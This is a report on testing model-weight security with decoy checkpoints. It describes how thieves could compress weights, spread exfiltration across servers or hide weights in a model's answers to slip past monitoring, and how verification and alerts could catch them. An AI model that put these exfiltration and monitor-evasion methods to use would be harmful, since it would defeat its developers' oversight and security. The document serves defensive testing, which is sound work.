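Suppose testers rehearse this theft on a decoy that runs on its own machine, answers a few test questions and sends out 1 gigabyte a day. If the alert compares each machine with its own past, the extra 50 gigabytes will stand out on the first day. The developer would conclude that it can catch such a thief within 24 hours, when someone stealing the real weights has a 38 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. The problem disappears if the alert covers the total for the whole network zone and the decoy's traffic leaves through the same connection. Otherwise, the decoy's machine has to send out a realistic volume of answers.

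A single decoy also can't imitate a theft spread over many machines. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 2.1-terabyte model, that is 210 megabytes per server, which may not trigger any per-server alert.

### Compressed weights and the wrong threshold

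A thief can compress model weights before stealing them. Brown and colleagues retrained heavily compressed models to restore their abilities, and concluded in 2026 that attackers could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss. Developers compress their own models much less because they need them to run quickly, while a thief can spend weeks repairing the compressed model afterwards.

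The table shows how compression would shorten the theft of a 2.1-terabyte model.

| What leaves the network | Size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time under a cap of 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 2,100 GB | 4 hours 40 minutes | 210 days |
| Half a byte per weight | 525 GB | 1 hour 10 minutes | 53 days |
| 16 times smaller | 131 GB | 18 minutes | 13 days |
| 100 times smaller | 21 GB | 3 minutes | 2 days |

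The last row is less certain than the others. Brown and colleagues' best evidence for sixteenfold compression comes from a model with 1.5 billion weights. A model with 7 billion weights lost more when they compressed it about tenfold, with its score on the MMLU exam falling from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, but they retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. They also estimated that a model with 70 billion weights could become 160 times smaller, but they lacked the resources for a full evaluation and based the estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. A developer should plan for sixteenfold compression and treat hundredfold compression as possible.

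Brown and colleagues also calculated how long a theft would take if the thief hid the weights in a model's answers to accounts the thief controlled:

T = M c / (E N s)

*T* is the time in days, *M* the size of the model in bits, *c* the fraction of that size left after compression, *E* the number of bits the service sends each user per day, *N* the number of accounts and *s* the share of the traffic that can carry hidden data. They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, up to 200,000 accounts and an *s* of up to a tenth. At those upper limits, with each account receiving ten pages of text and one picture a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and less than four days with 32-fold compression.

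If defenders have a fixed chance *p* of noticing the thief each day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues assumed that *p* was 0.1 percent. Even at 5 percent, compression would raise the thief's chance of success from 0.2 to 83 percent. Their value for *p* was a guess, and they acknowledge that they didn't account for more active thieves being easier to notice. An exercise with a decoy could help measure *p*, provided that the testers move about as much data as a thief would.

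A decoy made of random bytes isn't suitable for testing whether alerts would catch a thief who compresses the weights. If the control group requires an exact copy, the testers have to move all 2.1 terabytes and may set off an alert that such a thief would avoid. If the control group allows losses, the testers can shrink the file as much as they like, because it never worked as a model and nobody can tell whether they have ruined it. An open-weight model under a false name solves this problem, because the control group can require that the restored copy reach a minimum score on an exam.

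If the exercise only tests alerts on outgoing traffic, the testers could send out meaningless data in each of the sizes in the table and find the smallest that sets off an alert. This wouldn't test whether compressing the model would expose a thief. Brown and colleagues note that compression could be detectable on a hijacked server, but that the load on such servers varies a lot, which could hide it. For a realistic test, the testers would have to compress the decoy on a server about as busy as the real ones.

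### Checking a model's answers for hidden data

A thief who controls a server might hide stolen weights in a model's answers, which the company can't block without closing its service. Rinberg and colleagues designed a way to check for this. A language model chooses each token, or fragment of text, partly at random, based on a starting number called a seed. If the developer runs the model again with the same question and seed, it should produce almost the same answer. In the researchers' tests, rounding differences between runs left only about 2 percent of tokens in doubt.

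In this scheme, the system that passes answers to customers logs every question, answer and seed. A separate, trusted computer then samples these logs at random and calculates how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token. The security team reviews large discrepancies. The developer sets the threshold for suspicion by running the check on ordinary traffic and choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms.

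The check limits how much data a cautious thief can hide. If the checker would accept |A| different tokens at a given point in an answer, the thief's choice among them can convey at most log₂|A| bits, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. For an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that hidden data could make up less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. Compressing the model 16-fold first would cut that to about two weeks.

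False alarms are a problem here too. The abstract of Rinberg and colleagues' paper gives a rate below 1 percent, while the main text gives 0.01 percent. At four bytes per token, 1,000 gigabytes of output a day is 250 billion tokens. If the developer checks one answer in 10,000, a rate of 0.01 percent would still flag about 2,500 honest tokens a day. The security team therefore has to combine the results by customer, server or period before it raises an alert. The paper gives no general rule for this because nobody knows in advance how a thief will spread the data.

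Testing this check requires a decoy that runs on a server, because one in storage produces no answers, but the decoy's weights can be worthless. In Rinberg and colleagues' mathematical description of the attack, the thief tries to send a random string of bits instead of actual weights. Testers could likewise hide random data in the decoy's answers and see whether the security team notices.

For a fair test, the trusted computer needs its own copy of the decoy. If it compared the decoy's answers with the flagship model's, nearly every one would look suspicious, and the check would appear to work far better than it does. The decoy also has to answer enough questions. If it gives 1,000 answers a day and the developer checks one in 10,000, the trusted computer has only about a 10 percent chance of checking any of them on a given day.

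Even then, the result wouldn't show how much data a thief could hide in the real model's answers. That depends on how often honest reruns of the model give different answers, and the developer sets the threshold based on that rate. To test the real threshold, the control group could use its own test accounts and alter some of the real model's answers after they leave the server but before the system logs them. No tester would need access to the real weights.

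The decoy is more useful for testing the assumptions behind the scheme. Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the logs, predict which answers the trusted computer will check, or send anything out without a matching question. They also assume that information can't leave by another route, such as a hidden signal in the timing of the answers. Testers who control the decoy's server can try to break each assumption.

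### Lessons from fake explosives

Airport security has a similar problem. Inspectors can't carry real explosives through a working airport to check a scanner, so they use simulants, harmless materials that resemble explosives on a scan. X-ray scanners for hold baggage mainly measure a material's density and its effective atomic number, which describes how the material absorbs X-rays as if it were a single element. In *Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems*, Vahčič, Anderson and colleagues (2019) at the European Commission's research centre in Belgium report making rubber cylinders that matched explosives to within 1 percent in density and 2 percent in effective atomic number. The cylinders set off nine models of scanner almost every time.

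Airports also swab baggage and test the swabs for traces of explosives. The cylinders contained none, so they were no use for testing this equipment. The researchers made three more, each with 1 percent of a real explosive mixed in. Two worked well on trace detectors. The third contained a liquid explosive that didn't mix evenly with the rubber, and the machines found it less reliably than they normally would. A stand-in that works for one detector can fail on another, and fixing it may bring back some of the danger it was supposed to remove. Adding a fragment of the real weights to a decoy, so that a program that scans outgoing files recognises it, would have the same drawback.

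The researchers couldn't rely on theory to match the rubber to real explosives, because scanner manufacturers keep their calculations secret and effective atomic number has at least 11 definitions. Instead, they scanned more than 40 real explosives over 900 times and adjusted the rubber until it gave the same readings on the same equipment. A developer that buys its monitoring software may also not know exactly what the rules look for, and will have to compare the results for the decoy and the real weights.

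In *Simulants for Chemical and Explosive Threats*, Lawrence and Van Houten (2025) describe how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory compares a simulant with the real explosive. The laboratory runs both side by side in the complete system, including the current software, enough times to compare how often each sets off the alarm. Lawrence and Van Houten warn that researchers have sometimes chosen "convenient" materials simply because a detector responded to them. A decoy with a tripwire has the same flaw, because its alarm goes off for a reason unrelated to the real weights.

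A simulant can also be too easy to detect. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory notes in a set of slides that a scanner may not detect every real explosive, which limits what a simulant can show. The laboratory recommends telling users about known differences between a simulant and the explosive it imitates. Buyers may not otherwise learn of them, because there is often little evidence that commercial simulants have the properties their makers claim. ASTM, which publishes technical standards, is developing a standard for simulants to address this lack of evidence.

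A radiation detector that responds to a test source may still miss the real target. Technicians often check a gamma-ray detector with a small sealed piece of caesium-137, which confirms that the detector responds to gamma rays of caesium's energy. Enriched uranium's most prominent gamma rays have much less energy, and a thin layer of lead stops them more easily, so the check is weak evidence that the detector would find shielded uranium. Caesium also emits no neutrons, so testing a neutron detector requires a different source, often californium-252.

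For weights, the corresponding step is to list what each monitoring system measures.

| Monitoring system | What it measures | What the decoy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on file reads | Reads compared with the usual pattern | A similar history of reads by similar accounts |
| Alerts on decryption keys | Who requests a key, when and from where | Its own key, which programs request as often as the real one |
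| Scanners of outgoing files | Names, formats or known fingerprints | The real file format, and an entry in any list of protected files |
| Alerts on outgoing traffic | Bytes per hour or day | A realistic compressed size, and similar traffic around it |
| Checks on a model's answers | Differences from a trusted rerun | A running copy and a trusted copy |
| Tripwire on the decoy | Any contact with the file | Nothing, since it doesn't protect the real weights |

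A developer can compare the alerts by having an authorised employee read the same number of pieces of the real checkpoint and the decoy at three in the morning, from a machine they don't normally use, without copying anything out. If only one of the reads triggers an alert, the decoy doesn't match. The employee should repeat this several times, on different nights and in a different order, because the first odd read may change how the monitoring treats the next one.

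### Setting up the alerts for an exercise

Defenders shouldn't receive tripwire alerts from the decoy that testers have orders to steal. The control group can switch the tripwire off, but it is usually better to leave it on and send its alerts only to that group. The group then knows when the testers first read the file and can measure how long the production alerts took. If the first production alert comes five hours after that read, it is too late to stop a full-size copy leaving at 1 gigabit a second.

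The production alerts must not identify the file as a decoy. An analyst who sees "decoy" in a file path, or can look the file up in a list of decoys, will close the alert without investigating. The control group should also check for old rules that exclude test files from monitoring, since these would suppress the alerts the exercise is meant to produce.

Canaries elsewhere in the network should stay on, because a real thief might run into them too. The control group should record canary alerts separately from production alerts, since a thief on another route would have missed the canaries. It should also note when the defenders received the first tripwire alert. After that, they know somebody is inside and will read other alerts more carefully, so a production alert they notice later is weaker evidence that they would have noticed it without the tripwire.

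The decoy needs an access history before the exercise starts. A script could replay some of the real checkpoint's reads on the decoy a day later, using similar accounts, times and amounts of data. If the monitoring learns from past activity, the developer should let this run for several weeks. The extra reads will also create false alarms. In the earlier example of 50,000 daily reads, replaying 5,000 would add about five false alarms to the usual 50. Replaying all of them would double the defenders' workload and make a real theft harder to spot.

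Hiding the tripwire from the defenders creates a risk, because a real intruder may find the decoy during the exercise. Only the control group would receive the alert, and it might mistake the intruder for a tester. Someone in the group therefore has to be on call at all hours, compare every tripwire alert with the testers' log, and alert the defenders immediately if no tester was reading the file at the time.

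## How should an exercise with decoys be run and scored?

Nobody seems to have published rules for an exercise in which testers steal a decoy checkpoint, but a developer could adapt the official rules for two older kinds of exercise. European banks hire testers to attack their live computer systems, and American nuclear power plants defend themselves against mock attackers.

### Flags and target sets

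The European Central Bank (ECB) supports TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a common framework for testing banks. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), testers attack a company's live systems for at least 12 weeks, using the methods of criminals or states that might plausibly target it. The control group sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers to reach, for each system in the test. The Dutch central bank's planning template, the *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026), also calls flags "crown jewels".

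The company also has to write down what must happen for each flag to count as reached. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) gives two examples involving SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment messages. One flag requires testers to demonstrate that they could disrupt the bank's SWIFT infrastructure and delay payments, and the other requires them to demonstrate a theft of funds. Both flags are on real systems, but a developer could write one for a decoy in the same way: "The testers hold a complete copy of the decoy checkpoint on a machine outside the company's network, and the control group has verified it."

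Testers who get stuck can ask for a leg-up, such as an employee's account or information about the network. The control group logs each one. The ECB does not allow leg-ups that give testers the flag or switch off a security control.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used force-on-force exercises to inspect nuclear power plants since 1991. A mock attack team tries to reach a target set, a set of safety equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor's core or its spent fuel. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* explains that the attackers only simulate destroying the equipment, and that electronic devices stand in for weapons and explosives. A second guard force fights the attackers while the regular one keeps protecting the plant.

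In the NRC's nuclear security exercises, attackers pretend to damage a real target, so the exercise can't show whether their explosives would have worked. Testers with a decoy checkpoint actually steal it, but because it is fake, the theft can't show whether the real weights were as easy to reach.

Few developers could staff a second security team for 12 weeks, so the people defending against the testers will also be watching for real intruders. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC suspended its exercises because they would have distracted guards already on the highest alert. A developer should likewise postpone an exercise if its security staff are dealing with a real incident.

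### Should the testers know that the target is a decoy?

Testers behave more like thieves when they don't know that their target is a decoy, because they have to work out which file is valuable and have a reason to handle it carefully. If they know that the file is worthless, they may take risks that a thief with only one chance would avoid. Even a hint can change their behaviour. In the Tularosa experiment, testers who had read that there might be deception on the network were half as likely to try logging in to a decoy.

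The main reason to tell testers which file is the decoy is safety. If they can't tell the files apart, they might copy the real weights by mistake, which the decoy is supposed to prevent. An outside firm also needs a contract that sets out what it may take, which is hard to write without naming the file. For most exercises, these reasons probably outweigh the loss of realism, because the developer mainly wants to know whether testers can get a checkpoint out and whether anyone notices, not whether they can recognise a valuable one.

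A developer that wants to test whether thieves can find the right file could use a hold point. Before copying a file, the testers send its location to the control group and wait for approval, which the group gives only for the decoy. Similarly, under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), testers may need to contact the control group before they go on to capture a flag.

The hold point has two weaknesses. A refusal suggests to the testers that the file they asked for is real, so the method works only once with each team. The testers could also ignore the instruction and open the real file, so only employees who already have access to the weights should take part. An AI agent may misunderstand or ignore the instruction, so the control group should also block its access to the real store.

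Even if testers know about the decoy, they should not know where its tripwire is or which alerts the control group is timing, because they could plan around them.

### Should the defenders know about the test?

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) says that defenders should not know about the test until the attack is over, because otherwise the company won't learn how well it handles unexpected attacks. If the company tells them, the supervising authority may withhold the attestation, a document confirming that the test followed the rules.

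According to Power Magazine, a trade publication, the NRC notifies nuclear plants before an exercise, partly for the safety of staff and plant operations. But in an exercise that NRC (2013) described on its blog, only the attackers and the inspection team knew which target set the attackers were after. Current practice seems less secretive. In a 2026 staff document, the NRC says it gives the plant the attackers' approved plans beforehand so that the plant can prepare the people who will control the exercise.

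Defenders who don't know about an exercise might shut down servers that customers depend on, or spend a weekend chasing testers while a real intruder goes unnoticed. Telling them in advance reduces these risks, but then catching the theft shows little about how they would do in an ordinary week. If they miss a theft they were expecting, the developer has still found a serious problem.

A reasonable compromise is to announce that an exercise will happen sometime during the year, without giving the date or the target. People can't stay unusually alert for that long, and the announcement lets managers prepare for disruption. A fully announced test is better for adjusting alerts, since testers can repeat an action while defenders watch their screens. TIBER-EU includes a collaborative stage like this, called purple teaming, after the secret attack. A developer should exclude these sessions when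 calculating how often its defenders detect a theft.

### Telling a test from a real theft

The control group should be as small as possible. The ECB recommends a leader, a back-up, a few experts and a senior executive such as the head of information security. Members have to be in positions where they will hear about anything the defenders escalate. Before the test, the testers give the group their domain names, email addresses, infrastructure and file fingerprints, so that it can tell their activity from a real attack. For a decoy exercise, this list should also include the accounts the testers hold and the machines that will receive the stolen copy.

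A decoy makes it easier for the control group to make its most important judgement, whether a theft is real or part of the exercise. The testers have no permission to copy the real weights, so if data from the real checkpoint starts leaving the network, the control group can treat it as a theft without checking anyone's log. Earlier steps are harder to interpret, because a tester and an intruder might both steal a password or log in at an odd hour.

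Defenders shouldn't have to wait for the control group before acting, since a small copy of a model can be stolen in minutes. Cutting off the testers is a good result. The ECB wants the group to stop an escalation only if it would harm the business or involve outsiders who shouldn't be involved, for example if the defenders are about to shut down critical servers or file a police report. The group's leader then pauses the test and reveals as little as possible, so that the test can continue later.

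Someone who knows about the exercise, such as a dishonest member of the control group, could steal the real weights and pass off the alerts as part of the test. To make this harder, the developer can require two members of the group to agree before anyone dismisses an alert, and keep a copy of the testers' log where neither member can edit it.

### What proves that the testers succeeded?

The developer should choose the proof before the exercise starts, because different proofs cover different parts of a theft.

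| Proof | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A secret value stored in the decoy | The testers could read and decrypt that part of the file | Whether they could take the rest |
| A fingerprint computed with a new random number | The testers could read the whole file | Where they read it |
| A full copy on the testers' machine | The file left the network | Whether a thief could take the real one |

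The simplest way for testers to prove they had access to the decoy weights is to report secret values planted in them. The control group can put a different random string in each piece of the checkpoint, so testers who report 20 of 51 strings have shown that they could read at least part of 20 pieces. Because testers could collect all 51 strings while moving only a few kilobytes, this method can test permissions and decryption keys but not limits on outgoing data.

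A full copy is the best proof, and at the nine cents per gigabyte assumed earlier, moving 2.1 terabytes costs only $189. The control group can check it without reading it all. The group first cuts off the testers' access to the developer's network, then asks for the bytes at positions it picks at random. If the testers hold a fraction *f* of the file, the chance that they can answer *k* such questions is:

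*f* ^ *k*

Testers with 90 percent of the file would have about a 12 percent chance of passing a 20-question test, and about a 3 in 100,000 chance of passing a 100-question test. The group has to cut off the testers' access to the original before asking the questions, or they could look up the answers.

If the testers used lossy compression on the checkpoint, the restored bytes won't match the original, so the control group has to run the restored model on test questions instead.

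Whatever the exercise accepts as final proof of success, the developer should record intermediate steps as separate flags, such as reaching the storage system, reading a secret value, starting the transfer and completing it. An attempt that ends halfway then still produces a result.

### How should the testers destroy their copies?

The ECB recommends contracts that require testers to destroy the data they collect and to report any breach of their own systems. The testers delete the company's sensitive material after delivering their final reports. The ECB also prefers that they wait to clean up the company's systems until the replay, when the testers and defenders go through the attack together.

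Keeping the copy until then is reasonable for a decoy, whose loss wouldn't matter, but would be hard to justify for real weights. The testers should store the copy on an encrypted disk and let the control group hold the key. Destroying the key afterwards makes the copy unreadable even if somebody forgot to delete part of it. The control group can also search for leftovers using the decoy's fingerprint and any watermark. A forgotten copy would mostly cause confusion, although it could help an intruder learn to recognise the developer's decoys.

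On their way to the decoy, testers may collect working passwords, real internal documents and a map of the network, which are often more sensitive than the decoy itself. The developer should change every password and key the testers obtained rather than rely on a promise to delete them. The ECB also warns that backups made during the test may contain the testers' tools. Restoring one of those backups months later could reinstall a back door that the developer thought was gone.

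### Stealing the decoy and checking the real weights

A developer can partly make up for what a decoy leaves out by adding a limited test of the real weights. The testers steal the whole decoy and also show that they could have read the real checkpoint, but stop before copying any of it. The second part resembles a nuclear security exercise, in which mock attackers reach the real equipment without damaging it.

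Before the exercise, the developer places a small proof file beside the real checkpoint. The file contains a random value and has the same permissions and encryption key as the weights. Testers who report the value have shown that they could get past both the permissions and the encryption. They should try this before they copy the decoy, because a large transfer is more likely to alert the defenders and affect later tests.

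Testers who can open the proof file can also open the real weights, so outside testers should work with cloned accounts and leave opening the file to an employee. When the testers take over a clone, the employee confirms that it still has the same rights as the original account, then uses the original to open the proof file.

Stealing a matched decoy tests limits on outgoing data, alerts on unusual volumes and any rule that requires approval for a full copy. Reading a few bytes won't trigger these controls.

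| Decoy | Proof file | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | Read | A thief could probably have taken the real weights by the same route |
| Stolen | Not read | The decoy was easier to reach, or the testers found a route that leads only to it |
| Not stolen | Read | The testers could reach the real weights but not get a checkpoint out |
| Not stolen | Not read | The testers found no complete route in the time they had |

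If the testers steal the decoy but can't read the proof file, the developer should compare the settings of the two stores before reporting a weakness in the real one. If they can read the proof file but can't take the decoy, the limits on outgoing data may have worked, but someone with that access could still try a slower theft or carry a copy out of the building.

### Scoring the attempts

The ECB doesn't grade banks as pass or fail. Testers report which flags they reached, which routes worked and which leg-ups they needed, and the attestation confirms only that they followed the framework. The NRC has moved closer to grading. Its archived *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* describes the exercises as "not pass/fail inspections", but its 2026 document calls an exercise effective if the guards protected the target set, and ineffective if the attackers simulated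 destroying or compromising all of it. An ineffective exercise counts as a performance deficiency, and the NRC then judges how serious it is.

A developer could use the same grades and record detection separately. An exercise is effective if the testers fail to get a usable copy of the decoy out. A detection means that a production alert led somebody to respond before the copy was complete. An exercise can be effective without a detection, since a cap on outgoing data may stop testers whom nobody noticed. An alert that arrives after the copy has left is a miss, however quickly the defenders respond.

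The record should also list where the testers started and every leg-up they received. Suppose they get nowhere for four weeks, receive an engineer's account and then steal the decoy in two days. The developer has learned how well it resists a thief who already controls an engineer's account, but its evidence about a thief starting from outside is the four weeks without progress. If the control group hands over the file permissions and the key so that the testers can test only the limits on outgoing data, it should treat that as a separate exercise, because the ECB wouldn't accept such help as a leg-up.

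Even a perfect record over a handful of attempts is weak evidence. Suppose the defenders miss a fraction *p* of thefts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they catch all *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that is still consistent with a perfect record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If defenders detect all five of five attempted thefts, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on their miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45 percent. Defenders who missed 45 percent of thefts would still catch five in a row about one time in 20. The true miss rate may be much lower, but five attempts are too few to show it.

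| Attempts, all detected | Highest miss rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Established programmes make very few attempts. In 2014 the NRC cut the number of exercises it leads in each inspection from three to two. If the guards win every time, that cut raises the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the attackers' success rate from 63 to 78 percent. TIBER-EU requires at least three scenarios, but only one has to include a breach of confidentiality, so a bank might rehearse a data theft only once.

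If the defenders detect four of five attempts, the highest miss rate consistent with the result rises to about 66 percent. The calculation is the same, except that the left side of the equation also includes the chance of exactly one miss, 5*p*(1 − *p*)^4.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but people who have just caught a tester will probably be more alert the next day. Repeated attempts by the same team over the same route are also likely to succeed or fail together. An AI agent could easily make 59 attempts, but the result would apply only to that agent with those instructions. Real thieves also look for the weakest route, so they may succeed more often than testers whose attempts were chosen for convenience. The figure in the table is the most that a perfect record can establish about attempts like the ones in the exercise.

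### When testers abandon the decoy

If testers recognise the decoy and stop, as an AI agent might, the developer can't count the attempt as either a successful defence or a theft. The testers took nothing, but a thief who recognised a fake would keep looking for the real weights.

The NRC has a third grade for such cases. It calls an exercise indeterminate if an anomaly skewed the results so much that nobody can determine the outcome. Its examples include serious mistakes by the people controlling the exercise, and guards who win by using practices that their plan and training didn't anticipate. A decoy that gives itself away is an anomaly of a similar kind. An entry in the developer's report might read:

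> Attempt 4 was scored indeterminate. The tester, an AI agent, used an engineer's account to reach the production store on day 9. It read the decoy's header, concluded from the upload date that the file was a trap, and stopped without copying any weights. No production alert fired in the 3 hours and 10 minutes between its login and its last read. The control group corrected the upload date and reran the test as attempt 6, this time naming the target file in the agent's instructions.

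The entry keeps the useful finding that an intruder spent three hours near the weights without setting off an alert. It also records what gave the decoy away so that the developer can fix it.

Abandoned attempts can distort the miss rate. Suppose the testers make seven attempts, the defenders detect five and the testers abandon two. The highest miss rate consistent with the five completed attempts is 45 percent. That figure falls to 35 percent if the developer wrongly counts the abandoned attempts as detections, and rises to about 66 percent if both would have ended in undetected thefts. The developer should report the figure for the completed attempts alongside the range from 35 to 66 percent, especially if it can't repeat the abandoned attempts.

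### Government tests of AI developers

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that the US government fund regular attack exercises at AI companies. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into the systems that hold training data, computing clusters and development tools. Separately, private specialists would try to plant hidden behaviour in models. The precedent is Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only public tools. The weaknesses it exposed helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command.

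The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, it could become mandatory for leading developers with large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. The results would be classified, but companies would share anonymised lessons.

The proposal is about tampering with models, not stealing them, so using it to test weight security is an extension. But Banerjee and Aarne face the same tradeoff over realism. They recommend that the specialists attack replica training systems and representative checkpoints, because attacking a real training run could ruin it and waste millions of dollars of computing. They say they aren't confident the replicas would be realistic enough.

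Having a government team steal a decoy would avoid some of this problem, because the decoy could sit in the real production store. The government could also test a theft without taking possession of the company's real weights. But a developer that builds the decoy alone could give it stricter permissions or closer monitoring than the real weights. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the date and the testers' starting point, comparing the settings for the decoy and the real weights itself, and requiring the check with the proof file.

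The nuclear industry shows how hard it is to keep such tests independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes the scenarios for the exercises it leads with little input from the plants, but industry organisations manage both attack teams. In 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to leave exercises at operating plants to the plants' owners. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), the NRC revealed in April 2026 that it would phase out the inspections it leads. The group opposes the change. NRC staff had written that the exercises were still exposing weaknesses that weren't apparent from plants' security plans.

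If a developer passed a well-matched test, a regulator could infer that a capable team, with known starting points and known help, failed to take the decoy in the time it had. The regulator could also infer that the controls the team encountered worked on those occasions and that the developer could organise a response. This is substantial evidence for a regulator that otherwise has only written policies to go on.

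The regulator couldn't conclude that the real weights were safe against routes nobody tried, such as an untracked copy or a bribed employee. It also couldn't rank developers by their results. In a test with five thefts, a developer that misses one theft in five on average would detect all of them about 33 percent of the time, while one that misses one in 20 would do so about 77 percent of the time. Many weak developers would therefore score the same as strong ones.

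Pooling results from several developers helps estimate their average miss rate. If ten developers each detected five thefts out of five, the formula with *n* = 50 would give an upper limit of about 6 percent for that average, under the same assumptions, although one of the ten could still be far worse.

A failure is more informative than a pass because a single theft of a matched decoy shows that at least one route was open. If developers had to pass to get federal contracts, they would have a reason to argue for easier scenarios and hide weaknesses from the testers. A regulator may learn more by requiring developers to take the test and fix the weaknesses found, as the ECB's approach encourages, than by requiring them to pass.
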